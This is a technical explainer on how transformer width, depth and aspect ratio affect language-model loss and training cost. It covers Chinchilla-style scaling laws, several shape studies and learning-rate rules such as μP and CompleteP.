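# Scaling laws and model shape: predicting loss from width, depth and aspect ratio

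## What a fixed-shape scaling law predicts

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a language model will perform from a few quantities its developers choose before training, usually the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. Developers can seldom afford to train a large model more than once, so they train many small ones, fit a formula to the results and extrapolate to the large one.

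Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind published the best-known formula of this kind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted it to more than 400 training runs, then trained a 70-billion-parameter model named Chinchilla to test it. The law predicts loss from the number of parameters (trained weights) and the number of training tokens, so its prediction is the same whether those parameters form a few wide layers or many narrow ones. It is a fixed-shape law because the models used to fit it had fairly similar proportions. A shape-aware law also takes width and depth as inputs.

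### Loss, width and depth

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. At a loss of 2.2 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about 11%. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats raises that mean by about 1% in relative terms, so even small differences in loss matter.

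Most language models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a vector of m numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The vector passes through ℓ layers, also called blocks. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector, so the vector's length stays m. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

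The vector's length m is the model's width (many papers write "hidden size" or d_model), and the number of layers ℓ is its depth. The aspect ratio is m/ℓ, so a model with 32 layers of width 4,096 has an aspect ratio of 128. In most scaling work, and in the formulas below, D is the number of training tokens, but some papers on shape use D for depth.

### Counting parameters and compute

Nearly all of a transformer's parameters sit in a handful of matrices that every layer repeats. The attention step has four. Three of them turn the vector into a query, a key and a value, which the model uses to decide what to read from earlier tokens, and the fourth maps the result back. In the standard design each is m × m, which makes 4m² weights. The feed-forward step has two matrices, one that expands the vector from m to 4m numbers and one that shrinks it back, for another 8m². One layer therefore holds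 12m² weights, and the whole stack holds

N ≈ 12m²ℓ

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses this count and omits the small contributions from biases and normalisation. N is proportional to depth times the square of width, so a developer who doubles the depth must divide the width by √2 to keep N fixed.

The factor of 12 depends on the feed-forward design. Many recent models use a gated feed-forward block with three matrices instead of two. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that designers usually adjust the inner size to keep the parameter count the same. With an inner size of 4m, each transformer layer has 16m² weights, and a 64-layer model of width 4,096 grows from 12.9 to 17.2 billion parameters. The sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues list for the Chinchilla family match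 13m²ℓ + Vm almost exactly, where V is the vocabulary size, as though each layer had one more m × m matrix than the formula assumes.

The term in V comes from the embeddings. The input table and the output matrix each have V × m entries, so they add 2Vm parameters if they are separate and Vm if the model uses one table for both. This is a small correction for a large model but can be most of a small model's parameters. With V = 32,000 and separate tables, a model with 8 layers of width 512 has 25 million weights in its layers and 33 million in its embeddings.

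Researchers disagree on whether N should include embeddings. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the loss then followed a single trend in N, whereas with embeddings included it also seemed to depend on the number of layers. Hoffmann and colleagues counted them. Kaplan's group concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and Hoffmann's group found a power of 0.50. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of this gap to Kaplan's group excluding embeddings while studying mostly small models. They recommend counting all parameters. In an ablation in *Predictable Scale* (2025), which introduced the Farseer scaling law, both counts predicted about equally well near the fitted data, but the count without embeddings extrapolated better. The choice also affects comparisons between shapes, because 2Vm grows with width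 but not depth, so of two models with equal 12m²ℓ, the wider has more parameters in total.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that training takes. Multiplying a vector by a matrix costs one multiplication and one addition per weight, so running the model forward costs about 2N operations per token. Training also runs backward through the network to find out how to change the weights. At every matrix that means two further multiplications of the same cost, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the inputs, or 4N more. Over D tokens,

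C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out the computation attention uses to compare tokens with one another. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their fuller count was within about 10% of the estimate for six of their models, but McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025), in *Gemstones*, found the estimate too rough for extremely wide or narrow models.

### Chinchilla's law

The law that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed splits the loss into three parts:

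L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the size term, the extra loss a transformer would have with only N parameters, even if it were perfectly trained. B/D^β is the data term, the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The size and data terms together make up the reducible loss.

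The constants most people now use come from a replication by the research group Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 usable points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot, which gives the loss to within about 0.01. The original constants fitted these points badly, partly because of rounding in the published paper and partly because the optimiser had stopped before it finished fitting. The original constants implied that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of compute, while the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

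| Constant | Refitted value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| L₀ | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The errors on A and B are large, but the fit determines the predicted loss much better than it does the separate constants, because a larger B with a slightly larger β gives nearly the same curve. With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22%. The constants are specific to DeepMind's training text and tokenizer, so a model trained on other data will have a different absolute loss.

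A developer can use the law to predict the loss for a given N and D, or to find the compute-optimal split, which is the N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed C = 6ND. The loss is lowest where α times the size term equals β times the data term, which implies that N should grow roughly as the square root of compute. A later re-examination, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), perturbed the method and the results in several ways and confirmed the guidance.

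### Two models the law cannot tell apart

A model with 32 layers of width 4,096 has 12 × 4,096² × 32 = 6,442,450,944 parameters in its layers. A 64-layer model of the same size needs a width of 4,096/√2, or about 2,896, which gives 12 × 2,896² × 64 = 6,441,074,688 parameters, 0.02% fewer. Models with 8 layers of width 8,192 or 128 layers of width 2,048 each have exactly as many layer parameters as the 32-layer model.

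Suppose all four models have Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, with separate input and output embedding tables, and each trains on 140 billion tokens. The 32-layer model then has 6.70 billion parameters, including embeddings. The law gives a size term of 0.184 and a data term of 0.175, and adding L₀ brings the predicted loss to 2.176 nats. At about 21 tokens per parameter, this run is close to compute-optimal.

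| Layers (ℓ) | Width (m) | Aspect ratio | 12m²ℓ (billions) | 12m²ℓ + 2Vm (billions) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 6.44 | 6.97 | 2.174 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 128 | 6.44 | 6.70 | 2.176 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 45 | 6.44 | 6.63 | 2.177 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 16 | 6.44 | 6.57 | 2.177 |

The aspect ratio varies 64-fold down the table, but the predicted loss changes by less than 0.004 nats. That change comes from the larger embedding tables of the wider models, which the law counts like any other parameters, and not from differences in how well each shape learns. Without the embeddings, the predicted loss is 2.1786 for both the 32-layer and 64-layer models.

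Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained nearly this pair and report a loss of 2.298 for 32 layers of width 4,096 and 2.417 for 64 layers of width 2,816. Chinchilla's law predicts a gap of about 0.005 between models of those sizes. The reported gap of 0.119 is about 25 times larger and equal to about two thirds of the whole size term. This is weak evidence about depth, because Fahim and Karim trained each model once and used the same peak learning rate for every shape, so the deeper model may have had the wrong settings. They also give the deeper model's size as 6.38 billion parameters in one place and 7.08 billion in another; their formula supports the first. McLeish and colleagues, who adjusted the learning rate for width and depth, found that deeper models did better for the same compute. The pair still illustrates a kind of difference that no choice of A, α, B or β could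 reproduce, because N and D are almost the same for both models.

### Why the law has no term for shape

Hoffmann and colleagues relied on existing work for the width-to-depth ratio, but made their models slightly shallower than one earlier study had advised because shallower models ran faster on their hardware. Leaving shape out of their study was a reasonable simplification, since Kaplan and colleagues had already reported that loss changed by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes at fixed N.

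The data could hardly have corrected them, because width and depth rise together across the 50 model configurations. Depth runs from 8 to 49 layers and width from 512 to 5,120, but the aspect ratio stays between 40 and 109. The 32-layer model in the table above has an aspect ratio of 128, outside that range. McLeish and colleagues plotted the width and depth of earlier scaling-law models alongside those of well-known industry models and found that most of them lie along one line.

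A little algebra shows what this does to a fit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the true loss had one part that shrinks with width, p/m, and another that shrinks with depth, q/ℓ. Suppose also that every model in the study had the same aspect ratio R, so that m = Rℓ. Then N = 12m³/R, and the two parts add up to

p/m + q/ℓ = (p + qR) × (12/R)^(1/3) / N^(1/3)

This size term has the same form as Chinchilla's. The constant A combines p, q and R, and the exponent is 1/3, close to the fitted 0.3478. The law in N would fit every model in the study perfectly but mispredict the loss of a model with a different R. Nobody could recover p and q from the data either, because infinitely many pairs of values give the same A. Liu and Gore's *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) could not estimate separate width and depth coefficients from the Farseer models for this reason, since their width is strictly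 proportional to their depth.

Chinchilla's models vary a little in shape, but the variation correlates with size. Those below 400 million parameters have aspect ratios of 40 to 64, and those above 9 billion have ratios of 93 to 109. If shape affects loss, α probably includes some of that effect.

A better fit does not by itself make a law more reliable across shapes. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a newer formula in N and D. On the full Farseer data, its error is about half that of Chinchilla's formula within the fitted range, and about a third as large when extrapolating to other model sizes. This helps anyone building models with Farseer's proportions. But neither formula accounts for shape, and Farseer's data cannot show how much that matters for models with other proportions.

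A law that takes width and depth as inputs can predict the loss of a given shape and recommend a shape for a given compute budget. Developers need the prediction when something other than loss has fixed the shape, such as chip memory or the speed the finished model must reach, or when they want to compare a new design with a baseline of different proportions. Chinchilla's law can't recommend a shape, because it gives only N and D for a given C and predicts the same loss for every combination of m and ℓ with 12m²ℓ = N. A shape-aware law minimises the loss over m, ℓ and D together, subject to 72m²ℓD = C when embeddings are ignored.

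An error that adds the same amount to every shape's loss makes a law's predictions wrong but doesn't change which shape it recommends. If loss barely changes near the best shape, a law can predict loss accurately and still be far off on the best aspect ratio. Liu and Gore use their law both to predict loss and to recommend a shape. It has separate terms for width, depth and training tokens. When they fitted it to Chinchilla's models, the best aspect ratio came out at about 64, within the narrow range that DeepMind's models already covered.

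## How much loss changes with shape

Changing a standard transformer's shape while keeping its parameter count fixed usually changes its loss by 3% or less. That difference is small enough to ignore in a rough forecast, but it matters more when choosing between two models of similar loss, because lowering loss by 3% through scale alone can take nearly twice the compute. Shape also affects how long a model takes to train and how well it performs after further training, and the loss doesn't measure either effect.

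### Early experiments at fixed size

The idea that shape hardly matters goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, who trained transformers of a fixed size while changing one design choice at a time. When they changed the depth, they adjusted the width to keep 12m²ℓ constant. Varying the aspect ratio by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 (aspect ratio about 715) reached a loss within 3% of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600 (aspect ratio about 33), the shape of OpenAI's GPT-2.

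The models differed slightly in size, at 1.32 and 1.47 billion layer parameters, so Kaplan's group measured each loss against their fitted curve in N. Loss on that curve falls as N^(−0.076), so an 11% difference in size changes it by about 0.8%. Doubling the parameters lowers loss by about 5%, and lowering it by 3% takes about 50% more parameters. At this size the curve predicts a loss of about 2.3 nats, so a full 3% would be about 0.07 nats, more than three times the 0.02 nats by which they estimated that loss varies with the random seed. They called the dependence on shape weak because they were comparing it with the effect of size, across models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion.

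Depth seemed to matter a great deal until Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from the parameter count N. Loss then followed a single trend in N, except in models with fewer than two layers or extreme proportions.

Embeddings had made depth look important because they take up a larger share of a shallow model's parameters. Kaplan's models had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. Counting these embeddings, a 2-layer model of width 512 and a 12-layer model of width 328 both have between 32 and 33 million parameters. But the 2-layer model has only 6.3 million in its layers, while the 12-layer model has 15.5 million. If the 12-layer model reaches a lower loss, the cause could be its extra layer weights rather than its depth.

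The best shape also depends on the data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video and mathematics problems and compared aspect ratios at fixed N. Image and math models did best at a ratio of about 5, while the paper gives about 100 as the best ratio for language. The best image and math models were therefore much deeper and narrower than a good language model of the same size.

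Henighan and colleagues used a ratio of about 10 for their main runs on images, video and math, and called that approximately optimal too. The two figures may agree better than they appear to. The math models in the comparison of ratios had standard layers with about 12m² weights each, but those in the main runs had only about 3m² per layer. At the same N and depth, a model with 3m² weights per layer is twice as wide, so its ratio of 10 corresponds to a ratio of 5 in a standard transformer. Aspect ratios from papers with different layer designs are therefore not directly comparable.

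Work in particle physics suggests that the best ratio can also change with size. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) describes a sweep at four sizes between 10 and 100 million parameters, with the learning rate and batch size tuned for every point. The best ratio grew roughly as the square root of N, or about threefold over the sweep. Widening a model at fixed depth produces the same growth, because N is proportional to m²ℓ. The paper suggests that this may be why earlier physics studies got smooth scaling laws by varying only width. Their aspect ratios were wrong, but by the same factor at every size. A smooth scaling law is therefore not evidence that the models had a good shape.

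### Performance after fine-tuning

All of these results concern pretraining, the initial training on a large body of general data. Developers often then fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of a particular task. For *Scale Efficiently* (2021), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues pretrained more than a dozen transformers of different shapes and then fine-tuned them on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Pretraining performance depended almost entirely on model size, in line with Kaplan's result. After fine-tuning, the link between size and performance largely disappeared, and shape, particularly depth, mattered considerably.

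Kaplan and colleagues had found that depth made no difference to how well a model's loss carried over to other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia. That test involved no fine-tuning, so the two findings are compatible.

Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2024) studied compositional generalization, the narrower skill of handling new combinations of familiar parts, in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. McLeish and colleagues summarise the result as diminishing benefits from depth in transformers with fewer than 400 million parameters. Even a law that predicts pretraining loss perfectly cannot capture such effects, so a developer who cares about fine-tuned performance has to test candidate shapes on the task itself.

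### What a poor shape costs in compute and time

Work up to 2024 mostly compared losses. McLeish and colleagues also measured how much more compute a poorly shaped model takes to train. Their Gemstones are 22 transformers with 50 million to 2 billion parameters and deliberately varied shapes. The deeper models reached lower loss at equal FLOPs and scored higher on many of the study's nine benchmarks, which cover areas such as science and common sense.

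The pretrained models were benchmarked without fine-tuning, so this does not repeat the test in *Scale Efficiently*. The larger Gemstones scored only 28% to 33% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where guessing among four answers gives 25%. Differences between shapes on that test are therefore weak evidence.

To measure how shape affects efficiency, McLeish and colleagues calculated how many more FLOPs and GPU-hours each model needed to reach a given loss than the model that needed the fewest, after training on 300 billion tokens. A GPU-hour is one training chip running for an hour.

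| Resource | Worst overspend | Second worst | Third worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 55% | 47% | 40% |
| GPU-hours | 358% | 307% | 210% |

The model used 358% more GPU-hours than the best one, or more than four and a half times as many. Most other shapes seem to have done far better, since the colour scale on the FLOPs chart only goes up to 10%.

The worst shapes were narrow and deep. The most extreme Gemstones are 256 wide with 71 and 80 layers, which gives them aspect ratios below 4. By comparison, the deepest of the three models with about 2 billion parameters has 50 layers of width 1,536, for a ratio of 31. At equal FLOPs, some extra depth helped, but models that were made very narrow to allow for it were inefficient. McLeish and colleagues advise developers who are unsure to err on the side of a wider model.

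Part of the FLOP penalty comes from attention. In each layer, comparing a token with the tokens before it takes about 2Tm operations, where T is the context length and m is the width. The layer's matrices take about 24m² operations per token. The comparisons therefore add a fraction T/(12m) to the matrix operations, and this fraction grows as the model gets narrower. For a standard transformer with the 2,048-token context used for the Gemstones, it is 8% at width 2,048 and 67% at width 256. The estimate C ≈ 6ND omits the comparisons, so it underestimates the compute narrow models need.

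The GPU-hour penalty is much larger, and it depends on how the training software divides the work. The Gemstones runs used tensor parallelism, which splits every layer's matrices across several GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own slice, then exchanges partial results with the others before the next step. The number of exchanges grows with the number of layers. The arithmetic between exchanges grows with m², but the data in each exchange grows only with m, so the GPUs compute for longer between exchanges when layers are wide. An 80-layer model of width 256 has many exchanges with little work between them, so its GPUs spend much of their time waiting.

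Pipeline parallelism, which the Gemstones runs did not use, gives each GPU or group of GPUs a consecutive block of layers. Blocks communicate only at the boundaries between them, so adding layers within a block adds no communication between blocks. McLeish and colleagues therefore say that their GPU-hour results may not generalise to other ways of parallelising.

Their method still transfers to other hardware. They calculated GPU-hours from each model's average time per training step. The loss after a given number of steps does not depend on how fast the steps run, so a developer with a different cluster can time a few shapes on it and redo the ranking without retraining the models.

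Tensor parallelism is probably not the only reason that deep models are slow. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute and memory needed to run 400-million-parameter models forward over sequences of 4,096 tokens. As the aspect ratio fell from 76 to 9, the FLOPs per sequence rose from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion, and the memory needed to store the attention keys and values more than doubled. GPU-hours rose sharply at the deepest shapes, because a deep model must run more steps one after another on smaller matrices, which uses the hardware less efficiently. These measurements cover only the forward pass, so they do not give the slowdown in training.

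### Newer sweeps at fixed size

Wang and colleagues also measured loss, with more control than the early studies had. They trained models of about 400 million parameters in seven shapes, from 16 layers of width 1,216 to 70 layers of width 640. They trained each one on 8 billion tokens, about 20 per parameter, and tried several learning rates for every shape. They repeated the sweep for ten transformer designs that differ in how each layer's output is combined with the vector passing through the model.

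In the standard design, which normalises the vector before each step and adds the step's output to it, loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32 layers. The difference of 0.023 nats is 0.8% of the loss and about as large as Kaplan's estimate of the variation between random seeds. Random variation is still unlikely to explain the difference, because loss rose at each of the four increases in depth between 16 and 32 layers. If shape made no difference and the runs varied independently, five results would come out in that order once in 120 times.

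Embeddings do not explain the result either. The 32-layer model did worse than the 16-layer model even though it has more parameters in its layers, 309 million against 284 million.

The Gemstones showed the opposite, with deeper models doing better at equal FLOPs. They trained on far more tokens per parameter, up to 350 billion tokens each, and their learning rates came from a formula instead of a separate search for each design. The other study matched parameters instead of FLOPs, which makes the disagreement harder to explain, because a deep model uses more FLOPs per parameter and is at a disadvantage when FLOPs are equal. For a standard transformer at moderate aspect ratios, the effect of depth is small enough that differences in training can plausibly reverse its sign.

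Some newer designs gained from depth much more consistently. Hyper-Connections replace the single vector with several parallel streams, with learned mixing between them. Attention Residuals give each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, with weights that depend on the input.

| Design | Loss at 16 layers | Loss at 32 layers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
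| Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers, at an aspect ratio of 9, but variants that use fewer resources or are more stable did not. In the version of Attention Residuals that mixes blocks of layers instead of single layers, loss was lowest, 2.715, at 20 layers and rose to 2.730 by 32 layers.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 1.6 billion parameters. Attention Residuals still gained from depth, but Hyper-Connections no longer showed a clear improvement, perhaps because they need finer tuning at larger sizes. *Depth Memory* (2026) introduces another design, LDM, and tests it with the same protocol. At 400 million parameters LDM did best at moderate aspect ratios, but at 1.6 billion its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) fell with every increase in depth. LDM's developers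 reused the DepthBench learning rates without further tuning, so those learning rates may partly explain the change. Either way, the best shape at a small size does not reliably predict the best shape at a larger one.

### What a few percent is worth

Expressing the effect of shape as a percentage of the total loss understates it, because no model can remove the irreducible part. Henighan and colleagues interpret the reducible loss as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. A better shape can reduce only that distance, so the difference in loss between two shapes should be compared with the reducible loss.

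Suppose one model has a loss of 2.5 nats and another of the same size but a different shape has a loss 3% higher, a gap of 0.075 nats. If the irreducible loss L₀ is 1.8 nats, close to the refitted Chinchilla value, the better model has a reducible loss of 0.7 nats, and the gap is about 11% of that.

The next step is to convert the gap into compute. In the law that Liu and Gore propose, the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model falls as C^(−1/6). The worse shape has a reducible loss of 0.775 and must get down to 0.7, so its compute has to grow by a factor of

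(0.775 / 0.7)^6 ≈ 1.84

The worse shape therefore needs 84% more compute to match the better one. In general, the compute multiplier is the ratio of the worse model's reducible loss to the better model's, raised to the sixth power. This assumes that the developer splits the extra compute optimally between a larger model and more training tokens. Only training the same model for longer would take somewhat more compute.

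The result depends on L₀, which researchers cannot measure directly. Henighan and colleagues could not meaningfully estimate it for natural language even from the largest language models of 2020. The table shows the same 3% gap, at a loss of 2.5, for three values of L₀.

| L₀ (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) | Gap as a share of it | Compute needed to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 7.5% | 1.54 times |
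| 1.8 | 0.7 | 10.7% | 1.84 times |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 2.31 times |

The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted has no irreducible loss, and it gives a similar result. Its total loss falls as C^(−0.05), so closing a 3% gap takes 1.03^20, or about 1.81, times the compute. In both laws, total loss falls so slowly with compute that making up a few percent takes much more compute.

Assuming L₀ is 1.8, the same conversion puts the other studies' reported losses on one scale. From 16 to 32 layers, the standard DepthBench model got worse by 0.023 nats, which is worth about 15% more compute. Hyper-Connections improved by 0.030 nats over the same range, which is worth about 22%. Fahim and Karim reported losses of 2.298 at 32 layers and 2.417 at 64, so the reducible losses are 0.498 and 0.617 nats. Closing that gap would take (0.617 / 0.498)^6, or about 3.6 times the compute, if shape rather than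 the training settings caused it.

Extra FLOPs can also be converted to a difference in loss. The worst Gemstones shape needed 55% extra FLOPs. At a loss of 2.5 nats, that corresponds roughly to an 8% higher reducible loss, or about 0.05 nats, which is only 2% of the total. The conversion is approximate because the extra FLOPs came from training the same model for longer. But it shows that an 80-layer model of width 256, which almost no developer would choose, could look nearly as good as the best shape if the difference were reported as a percentage of total loss.

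### When a developer can ignore shape

The decision starts from how much wasted compute the developer would accept. If that is a fraction x of the budget, the largest loss gap that can be ignored is

(L − L₀) × ((1 + x)^(1/6) − 1)

At a loss of 2.5 nats with L₀ at 1.8, accepting 10% gives a limit of 0.011 nats, and accepting 20% gives 0.022. A limit much below 0.02 nats is hard to apply, because two runs of the same model can differ by that much if loss varies between random seeds as much as it did in Kaplan's experiments.

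Loss in the standard DepthBench models rose by 0.023 nats as the aspect ratio fell from 76 to 28. If each halving of the ratio has the same effect, one halving raises loss by about 0.016 nats, which is equivalent to losing about 10% of the compute. This estimate comes from one study at one size, but it covers ratios on both sides of 64, and Liu and Gore place a flat optimum for language models near that value.

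As a working rule, a developer can predict a text model's loss from N and D alone if the model has standard layers, its aspect ratio is within a factor of two of those used to fit the law, and an error of 0.02 nats would not change the decision. If the aspect ratio is below about 10, or the model uses a new residual design or another type of data, the developer should model shape explicitly or run a small sweep. If the budget is in GPU-hours, the developer should time each candidate shape on the actual hardware even when the predicted losses are equal, because the worst Gemstones' excess use of GPU-hours was more than six times their excess use of FLOPs.

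## Choosing and training the models for a shape study

A shape study trains models of different proportions and attributes the differences in loss to shape. That conclusion fails if the models are too alike, if the training settings suit some shapes better than others, or if the compute estimate is wrong for unusual shapes. Published studies have run into all of these problems.

### Which shapes to train

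The algebra on fixed-shape fits showed that a study cannot separate the effects of width and depth if all its models have the same aspect ratio. Training more models with that ratio does not solve this problem, which statisticians call collinearity.

The Farseer models are a clear example of width and depth growing together. *Predictable Scale* bases its main law on 21 model sizes, from 0.2 to 6.4 billion parameters, each trained on 11 to 18 different amounts of text. Fourteen of the 21 have an aspect ratio of 64, and the rest lie between 61 and 71, so the correlation between log width and log depth is above 0.99. The small deviations from 64 reveal little about the separate effects of width and depth. The largest model has 47 layers, where a ratio of 64 would have given it 52. If depth contributed 0.1 nats to the loss at 52 layers, having five fewer layers would add about 0.011 nats, about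 half of Kaplan's estimate of the variation between random seeds.

The Farseer team deliberately fixed the shape. They define a model family as a recipe that turns a parameter budget into exactly one architecture, and they expect each family to have its own loss surface in N and D. To choose the aspect ratio, they varied it at fixed model size, found a broad, flat minimum in loss and picked a value inside it. This is a sound way to study N and D, but the resulting law holds only for models with an aspect ratio of about 64.

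The Gemstones cover far more shapes. McLeish and colleagues aimed for 50 million, 100 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. At the larger sizes they trained one model of ordinary proportions, one wide model and one deep model. The 2-billion-parameter models had 27 layers of width 2,048, 12 layers of width 3,072 and 50 layers of width 1,536, respectively. The 22 models have 11 different widths from 256 to 3,072 and 18 different depths from 3 to 80, and their aspect ratios run from 3.2 to 320. The correlation between log width and log depth is about −0.3, which is weak enough to estimate the two effects separately.

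The team trained each Gemstone on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, and saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens. Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end, which reduces the loss, so a checkpoint from the middle of such a run is not comparable with a finished model. A constant rate avoids that problem, so one run yields a curve of loss against tokens. The suite has more than 4,000 checkpoints but only 22 shapes, so it gives much better estimates of the effect of training tokens than of the effects of width and depth.

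### Holding size constant

A shape study has to choose which measure of size to hold equal across models, and the choice matters most for small models. McLeish's group matched total parameters, including two separate embedding tables. The Gemstones with 3 layers of width 768 and 80 layers of width 256 both have about 104 million parameters, but the first has 27 million in its layers and the second has 79 million, so a difference in their losses can't be attributed to shape alone.

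Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, matched the number of layer weights, 12m²ℓ, instead. They trained 25 models in three groups with about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion layer weights, at aspect ratios from about 4 to several hundred. Total parameter counts still varied within a group. In the smallest group, they ranged from 75 million for 63 layers of width 256 to 189 million for 2 layers of width 1,408. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute varied too, by more than threefold.

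They dealt with this by comparing models at equal compute. They fitted a power law of loss against FLOPs to the most efficient shape at each of the three sizes, then measured how far above that curve each of the other models lay. Three points are few for a curve, but they span a 256-fold range of compute, and the comparison only interpolates between them. This approach requires an accurate count of FLOPs but does not depend on which parameters count towards N.

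### Learning rates for different widths

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that is too low wastes steps, and one that is too high makes the loss fluctuate or diverge. The best rate depends on the model's shape, so if a study tunes it on one model and uses it for all of them, part of the measured effect of shape comes from poor tuning of the others.

The maximal update parameterization (μP), developed by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, corrects for width. Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, regardless of the gradient's size. Each output of a layer's matrix is a sum over m inputs, where m is the width. A training step moves all m weights in directions that shift this sum the same way, so the sum changes by about m times the learning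 rate. Doubling the width at the same learning rate therefore doubles the change. Making the learning rate proportional to 1/m keeps the change constant.

Initial weights need a different correction. Because they are random, their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √m, so the rule makes their standard deviation proportional to 1/√m. The input embedding table keeps the same learning rate at every width because each token uses a single row, with no sum over m inputs. The rule also multiplies the final scores by a factor proportional to 1/m. A developer who follows μP divides the learning rate of the layer matrices by 16 when going from width 256 to 4,096.

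With these corrections, the best base learning rate stays about the same as width changes, so a developer can tune it on a narrow model and reuse it for a wide one. The original rule does not correct for changes in depth.

### Competing rules for depth

The vector that leaves the last layer is the starting vector plus the outputs of ℓ layers. Before training, those outputs are random and partly cancel, so their sum grows as √ℓ. Training then changes the outputs in related directions, so the changes add up in proportion to ℓ. To control both kinds of growth, researchers multiply each layer's output by ℓ^(−a) for some exponent a and adjust the learning rate to match.

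The starting point stays bounded only if a is at least 1/2. The changes from training add up to ℓ × ℓ^(−a) × the learning rate, and keeping that product constant requires a learning rate proportional to ℓ^(a−1). This gives two main candidates:

| Rule | Multiplier on each layer's output | Layer learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth correction | 1 | 1/m |
| a = 1/2 | 1/√ℓ | 1/(m√ℓ) |
| a = 1 (CompleteP) | 1/ℓ | 1/m |

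Yang, Yu and colleagues argued in *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) that a should be 1/2 because this gives the layers the most diverse features. They thought no value of a would let a developer tune the learning rate at one depth and reuse it at others. Dey and colleagues argued for a = 1 and called their version CompleteP.

Their argument concerns how much a layer can use its nonlinearity. A feed-forward block has two matrices in sequence. When both change, the change in output has a term for each matrix alone and a term for the product of the two changes. The separate terms shrink as 1/ℓ under either rule, as they should. The product term shrinks as ℓ^(a−2), which is also 1/ℓ when a = 1 but is smaller by a factor of √ℓ when a = 1/2. In a very deep model with a = 1/2, each layer therefore behaves almost as a linear function of its own weights, and the researchers call such layers lazy. A learning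 rate that suits a shallow model, where the product term matters, may then not suit a deep one.

To test this, Dey's group trained models with 2 to 128 layers of width 256 on 300 million tokens each. Only CompleteP kept the same best learning rate and initial weight scale at every depth. The group also tuned a 2-layer model and used its settings for the full grid of shapes. The table shows how much higher the loss was for the deepest model in each group than for a moderate shape, which had the lowest loss under μP and CompleteP.

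| Layer weights | Tokens per parameter | Moderate shape (width × layers) | Deepest shape (width × layers) | μP | a = 1/2 | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 200 | 512 × 16 | 256 × 63 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.091 |
| 300 million | 200 | 1,024 × 24 | 448 × 125 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.054 |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 1,984 × 32 | 832 × 179 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.044 |

At 1.5 billion layer weights, switching from μP to CompleteP removes about half of the apparent increase in loss from depth. A study that used only μP would have attributed the whole 0.084-nat increase to shape. CompleteP also lowered the loss at the moderate shape, from 2.302 to 2.286.

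The rules agree more closely on which shape is best than on how fast loss rises away from it. Under both μP and CompleteP, the best aspect ratio was 32 in the smallest group, 43 in the middle one and 62 in the largest, while the best models were slightly wider under a = 1/2. At 1.5 billion layer weights, μP kept the loss within 1% of the best down to a ratio of 38.7, and CompleteP down to 11.8. A study that uses an imperfect rule can therefore find the right shape but still badly overstate how much other shapes raise the loss.

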